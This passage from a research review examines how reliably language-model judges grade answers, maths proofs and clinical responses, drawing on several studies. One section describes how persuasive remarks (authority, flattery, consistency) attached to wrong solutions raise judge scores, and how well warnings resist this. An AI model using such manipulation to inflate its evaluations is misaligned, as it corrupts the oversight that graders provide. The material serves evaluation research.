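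The pattern was much the same on HotpotQA. Qwen3-8B's false acceptance rate rose from 46% to 73%. DeepSeek-V3.1's fell from 16% to 7%, but its false rejection rate rose from 38% to 68%.

### Reasoning from a stronger model

The results above all involve reasoning by Qwen3-8B, which the strong judges resisted. When DeepSeek-V3.1 answered Natural Questions instead, they accepted most of the wrong answers that came with reasoning. GPT-4o accepted 17% of DeepSeek's wrong answers when it saw them alone and 87% when it also saw the reasoning. The rate rose from 18% to 94% for DeepSeek, judging its own answers, and from 12% to 63% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The three weaker judges in this test accepted more than 90% when they saw the reasoning.

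The reasoning made the judges worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more lenient. GPT-4o already accepted 94% of the right answers without the reasoning, so that rate had little room to rise. Claude accepted five times as many wrong answers with the reasoning, but it also rejected more right ones (22%, up from 8%). Across the six judges, discriminability fell from between 1.4 and 2.6 to between 0.3 and 0.8, which is close to no ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

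Tu and colleagues hypothesize that DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible and well structured even when the answer is wrong, but they did not measure either quality. GPT-4o's results with the other generators loosely fit this hypothesis. Its false acceptance rate changed by −2 percentage points with reasoning from Qwen3-8B, +7 with Qwen3-14B, +6 with Qwen3-32B and +70 with DeepSeek-V3.1. The jump with DeepSeek-V3.1 is so much larger than the other differences that something besides gradually more polished reasoning probably contributed.

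There is also reason to be careful with Claude's numbers. When it saw only the answers, Claude rejected 9% of the right answers from Qwen3-8B but 71% of those from Qwen3-32B, on the same dataset and with the same instructions. Answers of a few words shouldn't produce such a large gap, and the paper doesn't explain it. GPT-4o's false rejection rates stayed between 6% and 20% across the four generators, so its jump from 17% to 87% is the safer figure.

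### Mathematics

On an easy dataset such as GSM8K, a judge can accept more wrong answers while its overall agreement with the correct labels rises. Qwen3-8B got 94% of the word problems right, which left only 30 wrong answers. As a judge, it accepted 12 of the 30 when it saw the answers alone and 26 when it saw the reasoning. Its agreement with the correct labels still rose from 75.2% to 94.6%, because it almost stopped rejecting right answers, but it would have scored 94.0% by accepting every answer.

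To avoid this, Tu and colleagues built a balanced set from MATH-500, with 70 right and 70 wrong answers by Qwen3-8B.

| Judge | Wrong accepted, answer alone (of 70) | Wrong accepted, with reasoning | Right rejected, answer alone (of 70) | Right rejected, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 37 | 59 | 8 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 24 | 61 | 4 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52 | 49 | 14 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 58 | 61 | 0 | 0 |
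| GPT-4o | 1 | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49 | 38 | 2 | 15 |

Seeing the reasoning took the two Qwen judges from doubtful reliability to being nearly useless. Llama-3.1-8B, unlike the other weak judges, improved when shown the reasoning, mostly because it rejected fewer right answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted 58 of the 70 wrong answers before it saw any reasoning, so nearly all of its errors here come from ordinary leniency, not deference to the reasoning. Oddly, GPT-4o did far better than two judges that are generally stronger at mathematics, and the paper doesn't comment on this.

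None of these judges could work through a problem before replying, and none is newer than 2025. Judges that can reason first might do better, but evidence from Cai and colleagues, whose judges graded answers about images, suggests that reasoning alone wouldn't remove the effect. Explanations still raised the ratings of wrong answers when the judges had to reason before giving a verdict, and when they rated answers on numeric scales instead of choosing a label.

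It is debatable whether a judge should look at the reasoning at all. Sound reasoning usually leads to a right answer, so it is legitimate evidence. Flawed reasoning is weaker evidence that the answer is wrong, because a model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning, and a judge that rejects such an answer makes a mistake. Tu and colleagues add that checking a chain of steps normally takes more knowledge than checking the final answer. A judge that can't tell whether the answer is right probably can't tell whether the reasoning is right either, and may have to rely mostly on how well it reads.

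### What happens when the reasoning stops making sense

To test how much the judges' decisions depend on the way the reasoning reads, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements at either the start or the end of the reasoning. One statement gave the length of the Earth's year, and another gave the number of bones in an adult skeleton. They used a different sample from Natural Questions, in which 44.8% of Qwen3-8B's answers were right. The table gives the percentage of all answers, right and wrong together, that each judge accepted.

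| Judge | Answer alone | With reasoning | Irrelevant facts at the start | Irrelevant facts at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.0 | 91.0 | 61.0 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.8 | 87.4 | 58.0 | 81.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4 | 85.0 | 74.8 | 88.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.8 | 97.2 | 92.8 | 95.4 |
| GPT-4o | 50.6 | 48.6 | 18.4 | 39.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.2 | 24.4 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

For the two smaller Qwen judges, four stray facts at the start removed the entire gain from the reasoning. The argument for the answer still followed word for word, so these judges were responding to whether the text was coherent from the first line as well as to the argument's content.

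The damage didn't make the models better judges, though. DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted only 1.0% of the answers when 44.8% were right, so it rejected at least 98% of the right ones. By the same arithmetic, GPT-4o rejected at least 59% of them. The paper reports only overall acceptance for this test, so we can't tell how many of the accepted answers were right.

"Fluency" is also a slightly misleading name for what changed, because each inserted sentence was fluent but made the text less coherent. A judge arguably has a real reason to distrust a model that starts talking about skeletons in the middle of a question about pop music. A cleaner test would keep every step relevant and only make the prose clumsier.

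Tu and colleagues also made the irrelevant statements false, for example by shortening the year to 100 days. This had less effect than the irrelevance itself. It lowered acceptance further for some judges, but acceptance did not fall steadily as errors were added. GPT-4o accepted 18.4% of answers that began with four true statements, 7.8% when three of the four contained errors and 23.4% in the version with the most errors.

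Cai and colleagues found something similar with a different control. They attached to each answer an explanation written for another question in the same field, which kept the vocabulary and style but had nothing to do with the image. All 14 judges became stricter. The average criterion rose by 0.95, more than twice the shift towards leniency from a fitting explanation, and the false rejection rate rose by 30.7 percentage points. Generic filler moved the criterion by only 0.08. An explanation therefore has to support the particular answer to make a judge lenient, and length and technical vocabulary aren't enough by themselves.

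Explanations from either of two models made the judges accept more wrong answers. When Gemini 3 Flash wrote the explanations instead of GPT-5.4 mini, the false acceptance rate rose by 12.4 points, almost as much as in the main experiment. On the medical images alone, the judges accepted 63.5% of wrong answers with no explanation, and a plain explanation raised that by 9.4 points. GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they came with explanations in the main experiment, but accepted more of them in a follow-up test on locating objects in pictures.

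The two studies found different effects on discriminability. The average d′ barely changed in the image study, but in the Natural Questions test it fell for every judge and collapsed when DeepSeek wrote the reasoning. One possible cause is that a judge looking at an image has evidence that the explanation can't alter, whereas a judge grading a bare factual claim can check the argument only against its memory. When Cai and colleagues replaced the images with blanks, d′ fell in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and explanation type.

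### Persuasive remarks on wrong solutions

Unlike reasoning, a remark such as "an expert has approved this" gives a judge nothing to check, at least in mathematics, where a solution is right or wrong regardless of who approves it. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added remarks like this to wrong solutions and left everything else unchanged.

The study used up to 100 questions from each of six mathematics benchmarks, and GPT-4o wrote solutions with deliberate errors in arithmetic, logic or notation. Fourteen judges, from a one-billion-parameter Llama model to GPT-4o, scored each solution from 0 to 5. There were seven types of remark, each with five wordings. The table covers the four judges in the main experiment across the six benchmarks, which gives 24 conditions per type. Percentages are changes relative to the score without the remark, and the last column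 averages all 24 changes, including the negative ones.

| Type of remark | What it tells the judge | Conditions where scores rose | Average rise where they rose | Average over all 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It has approved of similar solutions before | 22 | 3.55% | 3.2% |
| Authority | A mathematics expert has checked the solution | 18 | 2.49% | 1.5% |
| Reciprocity | The writer took care and deserves fair treatment | 23 | 2.34% | 2.2% |
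| Identity | A logical model would naturally agree | 20 | 2.33% | 1.8% |
| Majority | Most people agree with the solution | 11 | 1.41% | −0.7% |
| Flattery | The judge is expert and perceptive | 16 | 1.21% | 0.4% |
| Pity | The solution has limits, but the writer did their best | 7 | 0.89% | −1.0% |

The effects are real for some judges, but small. A rise of 2.49% on a typical score of 3.5 is less than a tenth of a point. The largest rise among the four main judges was 8%, from 3.88 to 4.19, in GPT-3.5-turbo's average score on 40 competition problems after a consistency remark. Only the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, showed much larger rises. Its average on the same problems went from 3.07 to 4.69 when the solution included a claim that an expert had approved it.

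Hwang and colleagues conclude that every judge they tested is vulnerable, but this does not hold for every remark. GPT-4o lowered its scores on five of the six benchmarks when a solution claimed expert validation, and on all six, by 4.5% on average, when it claimed majority support. GPT-4o mini lowered its scores on all six when a solution claimed expert validation. Perhaps these models treated the remark as a sign that something was wrong, as a human examiner might. The pity remarks include an admission that the solution has shortcomings, so the lower scores they received resemble the usual penalty for hedging.

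The experiment also has no neutral control, such as an added sentence that isn't persuasive, so it is impossible to tell how much of a 1% or 2% change comes from persuasion.

Even without a persuasive remark, the wrong mathematical solutions averaged about 3.5 out of 5 across the four judges and six benchmarks, from 3.0 with GPT-4o to 4.1 with GPT-3.5-turbo. The most effective remark added only about a tenth of a point on average. Fixing the scores wrong solutions get without remarks would therefore do far more to stop these judges from rewarding wrong mathematics than blocking the persuasion would.

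The judge may have scored generously partly because its prompt listed clarity, completeness and precision as criteria alongside correctness, so a clearly written solution with one slip could fairly earn partial credit. The human checkers confirmed that each solution had a coherent, traceable derivation. They did not check that the intended error made the answer wrong, and an error such as a misused symbol may not have done so. The study also set no pass mark, so its results can't be used to calculate a false acceptance rate.

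Combined remarks raised scores more than single ones. For Qwen2.5-14B, combining consistency and identity remarks raised average scores by 5.8% to 10.6%. In a pairwise test with the same judge on 100 questions, adding consistency remarks to one side's answers raised that side's share of wins from 36% to 42%. The other side's share barely changed (41% to 40.5%), so the extra wins came almost entirely from ties. Persuasive remarks seem able to break ties, but this test gives little sign that they can overturn a clear preference.

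The image study suggests that persuasive language adds nothing once an answer has a plausible explanation. Cai and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini rewrite explanations with 41 persuasion techniques, including expert endorsement, flattery and threats. On average, the rewritten explanations lowered the rejection of wrong answers by 12.5 points, about as much as a plain justification did. Three language models rated how much persuasive rhetoric each technique added, and these ratings did not correlate with the size of its effect. The techniques that worked on one judge were also poor predictors of what would work on another.

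### Warning the judge

Hwang and colleagues instructed the judge to disregard attempts at persuasion and grade only the solution. This reduced the effect of some remarks, such as appeals to consistency and pity, but did not help against others, such as appeals to identity and reciprocity. Asking the judge to write out its reasoning before scoring tended to make the problem worse, because the judge repeated the persuasive claims in its own justification.

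The paper presents this as evidence that prompting can't solve the problem. But it tested only one judge, Qwen2.5-14B, on one benchmark. The remarks had raised scores on that benchmark by only 0.1% to 1.8%, so the warning had little effect to remove.

Cai and colleagues tried five added instructions on ten judges. One warned that the explanation might bias the judge, another warned that it might be persuasive, and a third told the judge to summarise the explanation first. The other two worked better. Compared with giving judges explanations and no added instruction, telling them to be conservative about accepting answers raised the rejection of wrong answers by 25%, and telling them to work out an answer before looking at the candidate's raised it by 13%.

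Individual judges varied a lot around these averages. The instruction to be conservative raised Gemma 3-12B's rejection rate for wrong answers by 22.7 percentage points, making it higher than it was without explanations. The same instruction lowered InternVL3.5-8B's rate by one point. A developer would have to test the wording on the particular judge.

### Which flawed steps get through

In all of these experiments, the judge graded an answer or a whole solution. *C²-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) instead tests whether a judge can recognise a single bad step in an argument when its only task is to look for one.

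Mittal and Arike started with 450 mathematical solutions in which human annotators had marked every step as correct. A language model rewrote one step in the middle of each solution so that it still sounded natural but no longer followed from the steps before it, for example by reversing an inequality, swapping two quantities or applying the wrong rule. The judge read the solution up to that step and decided whether the step followed. Mittal and Arike also ran the test with the original, sound step in place to measure how often the judge wrongly rejected it (false alarms). The values of d′ and c below are calculated from the rates of missed errors and false alarms.

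| Judge | Flawed steps accepted | Sound steps rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 17.3% | 11.4% | 2.15 | −0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.3% | 29.6% | 2.15 | +0.54 |
| o4-mini | 8.0% | 10.4% | 2.66 | +0.07 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted the fewest flawed steps, but only because it was more willing to reject nearly any step. It distinguished good steps from bad ones exactly as well as GPT-4.1 did. All three judges did much better than most of those in the Natural Questions test, but the comparison is loose because a judge can check a step in algebra against the line above it, and these three wrote a brief explanation before giving a verdict.

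Mathematical symbols made up an average of 13.9% of the flawed steps that o4-mini accepted and 23.5% of those it caught. The accepted steps also contained more procedural words such as "let", "cancel" and "substitute". The judge caught 93% to 95% of steps with altered numbers or operators but only 81% of moderately reworded steps, which kept the topic and changed much of the phrasing. When it accepted a flawed step, its explanation tended to be an assertion that the step followed directly, with no checking shown.

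This suggests, but doesn't establish, deference to prose that sounds right. The 8% that o4-mini missed is only 36 steps, and the moderately reworded group had only 37 steps. The study didn't present the same error once in words and once in symbols, so the verbal steps may simply contain subtler errors. Length doesn't seem to explain the misses, since caught and missed steps both averaged about 12 words.

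Judges did much worse when they had to find the flawed step in a complete solution. They reported an error in 88% to 94% of the altered solutions but identified the flawed step in only 56% to 68%. They also reported errors in 40% to 55% of the solutions that had none. With so many false reports, a judge's report that a solution contains an error gives the user little information. Full proofs are also longer and less regular than these solutions.

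Missing steps were harder for the judges to notice than wrong ones. Mittal and Arike deleted between 10% and 70% of the steps from the middle of each solution and asked the judges to rate from 0 to 4 how much of the necessary reasoning was present. With 70% of those steps gone, the average ratings were still between 2.9 and 3.3, where 3 means most of the relevant steps are present. GPT-4.1 gave an average of 2.2 when it could compare the shortened solution with the original and a list of the deletions. Because this reference rating also comes from a model, the exact size of the overrating is uncertain. But GPT-4.1 was also one of the three judges, and it rated the same shortened solutions at 2.95 when it couldn't see the originals.

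## Well-presented proofs with fatal errors

A mathematical proof is harder to grade than the solutions in the previous section because it often has no final answer to compare with a key. If a problem asks for a proof that some statement holds for every prime number, every attempt ends with that conclusion, whether or not the argument works. The grader has to check the argument itself, and one false step can invalidate the whole proof.

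A correct final answer is weak evidence of a sound proof. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had people check the proofs behind correct final answers. Requiring a valid proof as well lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by about 8% and o3's by almost 30%. A judge also can't rely on a model to flag its own wrong proofs. Only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions included a statement that the model could not solve the problem, and all but five of those came from o3.

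### Grading with and without a marking scheme

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, tested judges on 435 proofs. Three models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) wrote the proofs for 145 problems from six competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Experts with experience of such competitions scored each proof from 0 to 7, using a marking scheme for each problem that listed the steps that earn points and the mistakes that lose them. They could also credit other valid methods. Two experts independently scored 41% of the proofs, and their scores differed by at most one point 87.5% of the time. The experts could also consult an AI-generated judgment, so their scores may lean slightly towards AI scores.

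Six models then graded the same proofs with different amounts of help. The table gives the average difference between the judge's score and the experts' score, in points out of 7.

| Judge | No help | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.92 | +0.48 | −0.38 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | +1.03 | +0.80 | −0.18 | +0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.50 | +1.29 | +0.15 | +0.63 |
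| o4-mini | +1.57 | +0.95 | +0.31 | +0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.58 | +2.45 | +0.42 | +0.73 |
| GPT-4o | +2.61 | +1.89 | +1.00 | +1.82 |

Every judge scored proofs too high when it had neither a reference solution nor a marking scheme. A reference solution reduced the error a little, and a marking scheme reduced it much more, probably because only the scheme shows how many marks an incomplete proof should get.

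Some of the benefit comes from giving the judge the same marking scheme that the experts used. With that scheme and the reference solution, o3's scores were too high or too low by an average of 0.96 points. The average error was 1.16 or 1.20 points with a newly generated scheme, 1.33 with the reference solution alone, and 1.68 with no help. A developer who writes a scheme without knowing how the experts will mark should therefore expect less than half of the improvement that the experts' scheme gave over the reference solution alone.

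The over-scoring was worst on weak proofs. On proofs that scored 0 to 2, o3 without either aid gave 1.7 points more on average than o3 with both. On proofs that scored 5 to 7, it gave 0.8 points fewer. These figures compare o3 with and without the aids, not with the experts, although o3 with both aids matched the experts closely on average.

A judge that could not tell good proofs from bad ones would produce a similar pattern, because it would give every proof a middling score, too high for weak proofs and too low for strong ones. The experts' average score was about 2.4, so a judge that gave every proof 3.5 would over-score by 1.1 points on average, roughly what GPT-5 did without help. The four judges below GPT-5 in the table over-scored by more.

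GPT-4o's leniency is clearest on proofs by two small models. The experts gave about 70% of these proofs a score of 0. When GPT-4o graded without help, its scores differed from the experts' by 3.9 points on average and were within one point of them on only 5.6% of the proofs.

### The twenty largest disagreements

Without help, o3 gave a proof for a 2022 Putnam competition problem 7 out of 7 and called it "essentially correct". With the reference solution and marking scheme, it identified a central inequality that fails for some values and gave the same proof 1 out of 7. Ma and colleagues inspected the 20 cases with the largest gaps, all of at least four points, and found that 80% combined sophisticated presentation with fundamental logical errors.

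That is 16 proofs, and with so few cases the true share could be roughly 58% to 92%. The way the cases were picked is a bigger problem. If o3 with help is usually right, most proofs on which the two versions disagree by four points must contain a serious error that the other version missed, so selecting those proofs nearly guarantees the "fundamental logical errors".

The way the proofs were selected does not guarantee that they look sophisticated, but there is no count of how many of the other flawed proofs looked just as sophisticated. Reasoning models write most of their proofs in this style. If 80% of their flawed proofs look sophisticated, then about 16 out of 20 would look sophisticated even if presentation had no effect on the judge. The sample shows that o3 can give full marks to a polished proof with a fatal error, but not how often this happens or whether the polish was the reason.

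ProofGrader, a judge built by Ma and colleagues, takes the median of five o3 scores, each produced with both aids, but it still over-scored 10.8% of proofs by more than one point. Some of these proofs closely followed the outline of the marking scheme although their central claim was false. Others used an elaborate framework without showing that it applied, such as an argument about paths that didn't establish that the paths don't cross. A wrong proof may thus earn points for a superficial resemblance to the marking scheme.

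### University-level proofs

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) covered upper-undergraduate and early-graduate mathematics rather than competition problems. Five models attempted 272 problems from ten fields, and 48 experts with doctoral-level training spent more than 1,000 hours grading the proofs. The possible scores were 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1, and 0.9 or more counted as a pass. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs.

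Seven models then graded the same proofs with a rubric for each problem. Using the experts' rubric, GPT-5.2 Pro accepted 38.0% of the proofs the experts failed, DeepSeek-V3 39.6% and Llama 4 Maverick 74.8%. A stricter rubric, which penalised advanced theorems used without proof, lowered these rates by only three to five points. The table gives the results for all seven judges on the stricter rubric, with d′ and c calculated from the two error rates.

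| Judge | Failed proofs accepted | Passed proofs rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 34.4% | 11.0% | 1.63 | −0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 16.1% | 1.37 | −0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 39.4% | 10.1% | 1.54 | −0.50 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 41.1% | 7.7% | 1.65 | −0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.5% | 7.9% | 1.63 | −0.60 |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 59.5% | 6.3% | 1.29 | −0.89 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.1% | 3.4% | 1.24 | −1.21 |

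All seven judges were lenient, and they differed more in leniency than in their ability to tell good proofs from bad ones. Llama 4 Maverick accepted twice as many failed proofs as GPT-5.2 Pro, mainly because its threshold for accepting a proof was much lower.

Gonzalez and colleagues overstate the problem when they describe Llama 4 Maverick as approving nearly three-quarters of logically flawed proofs. They count a score of 0.75 as a failure, although under the rubric a nearly accurate proof with one small mistake gets that score. Some experts also took marks off for style. One gave 0.75 to an algebra proof while calling it "in my view the best solution", and complained mainly about missing references and unnecessary steps. If an AI judge had given the same proof 0.9, that would have counted as a false acceptance.

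### A missing assumption in graph theory

One of the benchmark's graph-theory problems shows how a proof can read well and still be seriously incomplete. A plane graph is a set of points joined by lines that do not cross. The lines divide the plane into regions called faces, including the area outside the drawing. The graph's dual has a point in each face and, for each original line, a new line that crosses it and joins the faces on either side. The dual has as many faces as the original graph has points only if the original graph is connected, meaning all in one piece.

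If a graph isn't connected, its dual can have fewer faces than the graph has points. Two separate triangles have six points, six lines and three faces (the two insides and the shared outside), so their dual has three points and six lines. By Euler's formula for a connected plane graph, points − lines + faces = 2, the dual has five faces, one fewer than the triangles' six points. An argument that never uses connectedness would also apply to the two triangles, so it can't be a valid proof that the numbers match.

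None of the five models' proofs used the assumption, and the expert gave each of them 0.5 for that reason. The paper quotes an AI judge that gave one such proof 0.9, praising a "well-structured proof" and a "mathematically sound" construction without mentioning connectedness. The paper attributes the comment to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote some of the proofs but is not listed among the seven judges, so the attribution may be a mistake.

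The comment suggests that good presentation swayed the judge, but it is poor evidence of what produced the score. The judges in this study gave a number first and justified it only when a second prompt asked them to. The judge might also have missed the assumption in a clumsily written version, because omissions are hard to notice however a proof is written.

### Missing a flaw and excusing it

A judge can also give credit to a proof after finding the flaw in it. One analysis problem required a function that belongs to the class L^p but to none of the related classes L^q. GPT-5.2 Pro found that the proposed function belonged to L^q for every q smaller than p and that the suggested adjustment could not fix this, but it still awarded 0.5 because the proof established part of what was required. The experts gave two of the attempts at this problem 0 and 0.25.

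GPT-5.2 Pro had detected the error by the time it wrote the comment, despite the proof's presentation. It differed from the experts in how many marks it gave a failed proof, which a firmer marking rule might fix. Such a rule would not help a judge that misses the error, and the writing could have misled only that kind of judge.

GPT-5.2 Pro sometimes awarded 0.25 or 0.5 to a response that contained only the restated problem and an error message, even though it noted that there was no mathematical argument. It also gave 0.25 to a coherent proof of an unrelated theorem. These scores are below the pass mark, so they don't contribute to the false acceptance rates above. They do raise GPT-5.2 Pro's average score, which was 0.830, compared with 0.795 for the experts.

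Judges sometimes disagree about the same problem. One task asked for a symmetric Venn diagram made of identical convex polygons, which Gonzalez and colleagues report is impossible for six or more polygons. Gemini 3.0 Pro recognised that the construction was impossible but still gave it 0.5, while Llama 4 Maverick called it rigorous and gave it 0.9. Only Llama's verdict might be a case of deference to a wrong answer, because Gemini identified the error.

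It is hard to say how common each kind of error is. The judges explained their scores after giving them, so a judge may have missed a flaw while scoring and noticed it only when asked for reasons. Gonzalez and colleagues also looked at runs in which judges could write an analysis before or after deciding. They report that judges frequently identified substantial flaws and still gave passing or generous scores, but they give no count.

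The experts excused errors too. On the Venn diagram problem, one expert comment begins "The solution is wrong", yet the score is 0.75. Two other solutions earned points partly because the problem was so hard.

In another case the experts may have been too harsh. Gonzalez and colleagues report that nearly every judge gave 0.9 to proofs of an algebra statement they describe as false. According to the judges' comments, the statement was that the quotient of the polynomial ring K[x, y] by a polynomial p is an integral domain exactly when p is irreducible. This is a standard result, true for every p except zero. If the comments describe the statement correctly, a sound proof of it deserved far more than the 0 that the experts gave some attempts. However, at least one of those attempts also contained a false claim about the ring.

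### How close the better judges come to human graders

Results on competition proofs are much more encouraging when the judge only has to decide whether a proof is correct. The Open Proof Corpus contains 5,062 proofs by six models, covering 1,010 problems. Thirteen people who had competed at the IMO, or reached the final stages of selection for it, labelled the proofs correct or incorrect. Dekoninck and colleagues tested judges on 292 of these proofs, 36% of which were correct.

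| Judge | Accuracy, one verdict | Accuracy, majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.3% | 90.8% |
| Grok 4 | 88.3% | 89.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | 88.1% |
| o3 | 83.1% | 84.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.4% | 60.8% |

Two people grading the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time, so GPT-5 agreed with human graders about as often as they agreed with each other. GPT-4.1 did worse than a judge that rejected every proof, which would have scored 64%. GPT-5 reasons at length before it answers and GPT-4.1 does not, which probably explains much of the difference.

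Dekoninck and colleagues estimate from the 90.4% that each human grader is wrong about 5% of the time, assuming that graders make mistakes independently. That assumption is doubtful for well-hidden errors. If two graders overlook the same false step, they still agree, and an AI judge that also overlooks it is marked correct.

Three of the QEDBench judges (GPT-5.2 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro) are newer than these. They agreed with the experts more often than the other four, but still on only about 82% of pass-or-fail decisions under the stricter rubric. A judge that passed everything would have scored 67.7%. The mathematics is more advanced, and the pass mark of 0.9 forces a decision on many nearly correct proofs, so this result doesn't mean that judges got worse. By early 2026, the best judges almost matched human graders on competition proofs, but they still accepted more than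 a third of the university-level proofs that experts had failed. Stronger models have since replaced all of these judges, so current judges may have different error rates.

The two competition studies seem to disagree about reference solutions, but they tested different tasks. In the Open Proof Corpus, adding a reference solution changed accuracy by between −2.7 and +4.7 percentage points, and GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 89.3% to 89.0%. To decide whether a proof is correct, a judge has to find any error in it, and a sound solution to the same problem may not help with that. But the solution partly reveals how much work a flawed proof leaves undone, which a judge needs to know to choose between 2 and 4 points.

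### Polish or ignorance

A judge that accepts a polished wrong proof may not know enough mathematics to find the error. In tests by Dekoninck and colleagues, three of the four models that judged their own proofs were less accurate on them than on any other model's. o3 judged 76.9% of its own proofs correctly, compared with 85% to 88% of those by the other three models. A model that makes a mistake while writing a proof will probably make it again while reading one, however the proof is worded. In the study by Ma and colleagues, o3 without help also over-scored proofs for problems it could not solve, by 1.4 points relative to o3 with help.

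QEDBench gives little support to another possible explanation for the results on a model's own proofs, that a judge favours its own style. After accounting for proof quality and judge strictness, Gonzalez and colleagues found that judges gave proofs from their own model family at most 0.033 extra points out of 1.

The most direct evidence that polish influences judges is a correlation between their scores and the density of mathematical typesetting in a proof. The correlation was 0.17 for Qwen 2.5 Max and 0.16 for Llama 4 Maverick, the two most lenient judges, and close to zero for GPT-5.2 Pro. For those two, density accounts for less than 3% of the variation in scores. Better proofs may also contain more formulas, so some of the correlation may reflect quality rather than appearance.

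None of these three studies compared verdicts on the same flawed proof in plainer and more polished prose. The rewriting would need care, because a plainer version could make the error easier to see, and a better verdict would then reflect the proof's clarity rather than the judge's resistance to polish. Hwang and colleagues kept wrong solutions fixed while adding persuasive remarks, but the solutions were short and the effects were small.

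### Sound proofs marked down

Judges also reject proofs that experts accept. ProofGrader under-scored 12.2% of proofs by more than one point, a slightly larger share than it over-scored. In some of these, the model writing the proof started with a wrong approach, abandoned it and then gave a complete proof. Experts graded the final argument, but ProofGrader counted the early errors and gave scores close to zero. Deleting the abandoned attempt would leave the proof just as correct, so the attempt is a surface cue that lowers the score, much as a hedge does.

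In other cases ProofGrader took marks off twice for one flaw, or treated a trivial slip as fatal. One valid geometry proof had a mislabelled point, and ProofGrader marked every later step that depended on it as unproven.

In QEDBench, whether judges scored proofs too high or too low depended on the field. Llama 4 Maverick over-scored combinatorics proofs by 0.36 on average, while Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3 under-scored complex analysis proofs by 0.15 and 0.14. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that experts accept complex analysis proofs that leave routine steps unstated, whereas the judges mark them down. Applying a single correction for leniency across fields would therefore make Grok 4's and DeepSeek-V3's scores in complex analysis less accurate.

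One of the paper's examples of undue harshness may be another case of leniency. The problem required a proof of a partly false statement about minimum spanning trees, the sets of links that connect a whole network with the smallest total weight. A model refuted the statement and claimed that one of its two conditions was enough by itself to characterise networks with a unique minimum spanning tree. DeepSeek-V3 called this accurate but gave only 0.75, because the model had not proved what it was asked to prove. Gonzalez and colleagues present the deduction as a penalty for a correct answer. But one of their own experts called the same claim wrong in a solution by GPT-5 Pro and gave that solution 0.25.

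## Long, technical and polished clinical answers

A clinical answer usually combines a recommendation with doses, warnings and follow-up, whereas a proof's validity depends on its chain of steps. Most parts of a clinical answer can be right while one of them is dangerous.

Suppose a patient asks how to take methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis. The normal schedule is one dose a week, and taking the drug every day can be fatal. One invented answer reads, "Take 15 mg of methotrexate by mouth every day." Another has three headed lines: "Dose: methotrexate 15 mg PO daily. Supplementation: folic acid 5 mg once weekly. Monitoring: full blood count, renal function and liver enzymes every two weeks initially." (PO means "by mouth".)

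A judge grading the plain answer has to check only the dose and how often the patient takes it. The structured answer contains the same error, but it also covers the supplement, the blood tests and their timing, all of which are standard advice. A judge that goes by its overall impression could pass the structured answer because it is mostly right. In a paired design, that answer would be cut to something like "Dose: methotrexate 15 mg PO daily", which claims no more than the plain one. None of the clinical studies below tests judges on such pairs. They compare whole answers that differ in both content and style, or they change the content without controlling the style.

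### Reversing the content of an answer

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations, each with criteria that clinicians wrote for grading the response. A judge reads the conversation, the response and one criterion, then decides whether the response meets it.

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether a judge's verdict depends on the response's content. They sampled 500 conversations and took one criterion from each. Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, wrote one response meant to meet the criterion and one meant to violate it, and the researchers inspected the pairs by hand. Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, then judged the two responses separately. The table shows its verdicts on the 493 valid pairs.

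| Response meant to meet the criterion | Response meant to violate it | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Rejected | 186 | 37.7% |
| Accepted | Accepted | 107 | 21.7% |
| Rejected | Rejected | 112 | 22.7% |
| Rejected | Accepted | 88 | 17.8% |

Only the first row is right, and a judge that tossed a coin for each response would land there 25% of the time. Adding up the rows, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 59.4% of the responses meant to meet the criterion and 39.6% of those meant to violate it. That gives a discriminability d′ of about 0.5 and a criterion c of almost exactly zero. The judge was neither lenient nor strict, but it could barely tell the two kinds of response apart. (The paper says that the verdict stayed the same in 39.6% of pairs, but its own counts give 44.4%.)

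A judge this insensitive to content must be basing many of its verdicts on something else, possibly deference. The experiment doesn't show what. Bagaria and colleagues did not control the length, layout or tone of the two responses, so any of these may have influenced the judge.

Chance could also explain the judge's errors. The researchers used a temperature of 1.0 for all model queries, which makes the output fairly random, and they report no repeat judgments of the same response. The 88 pairs that the judge got backwards look more like random error than a bias toward polished writing, since the same model wrote both responses in each pair.

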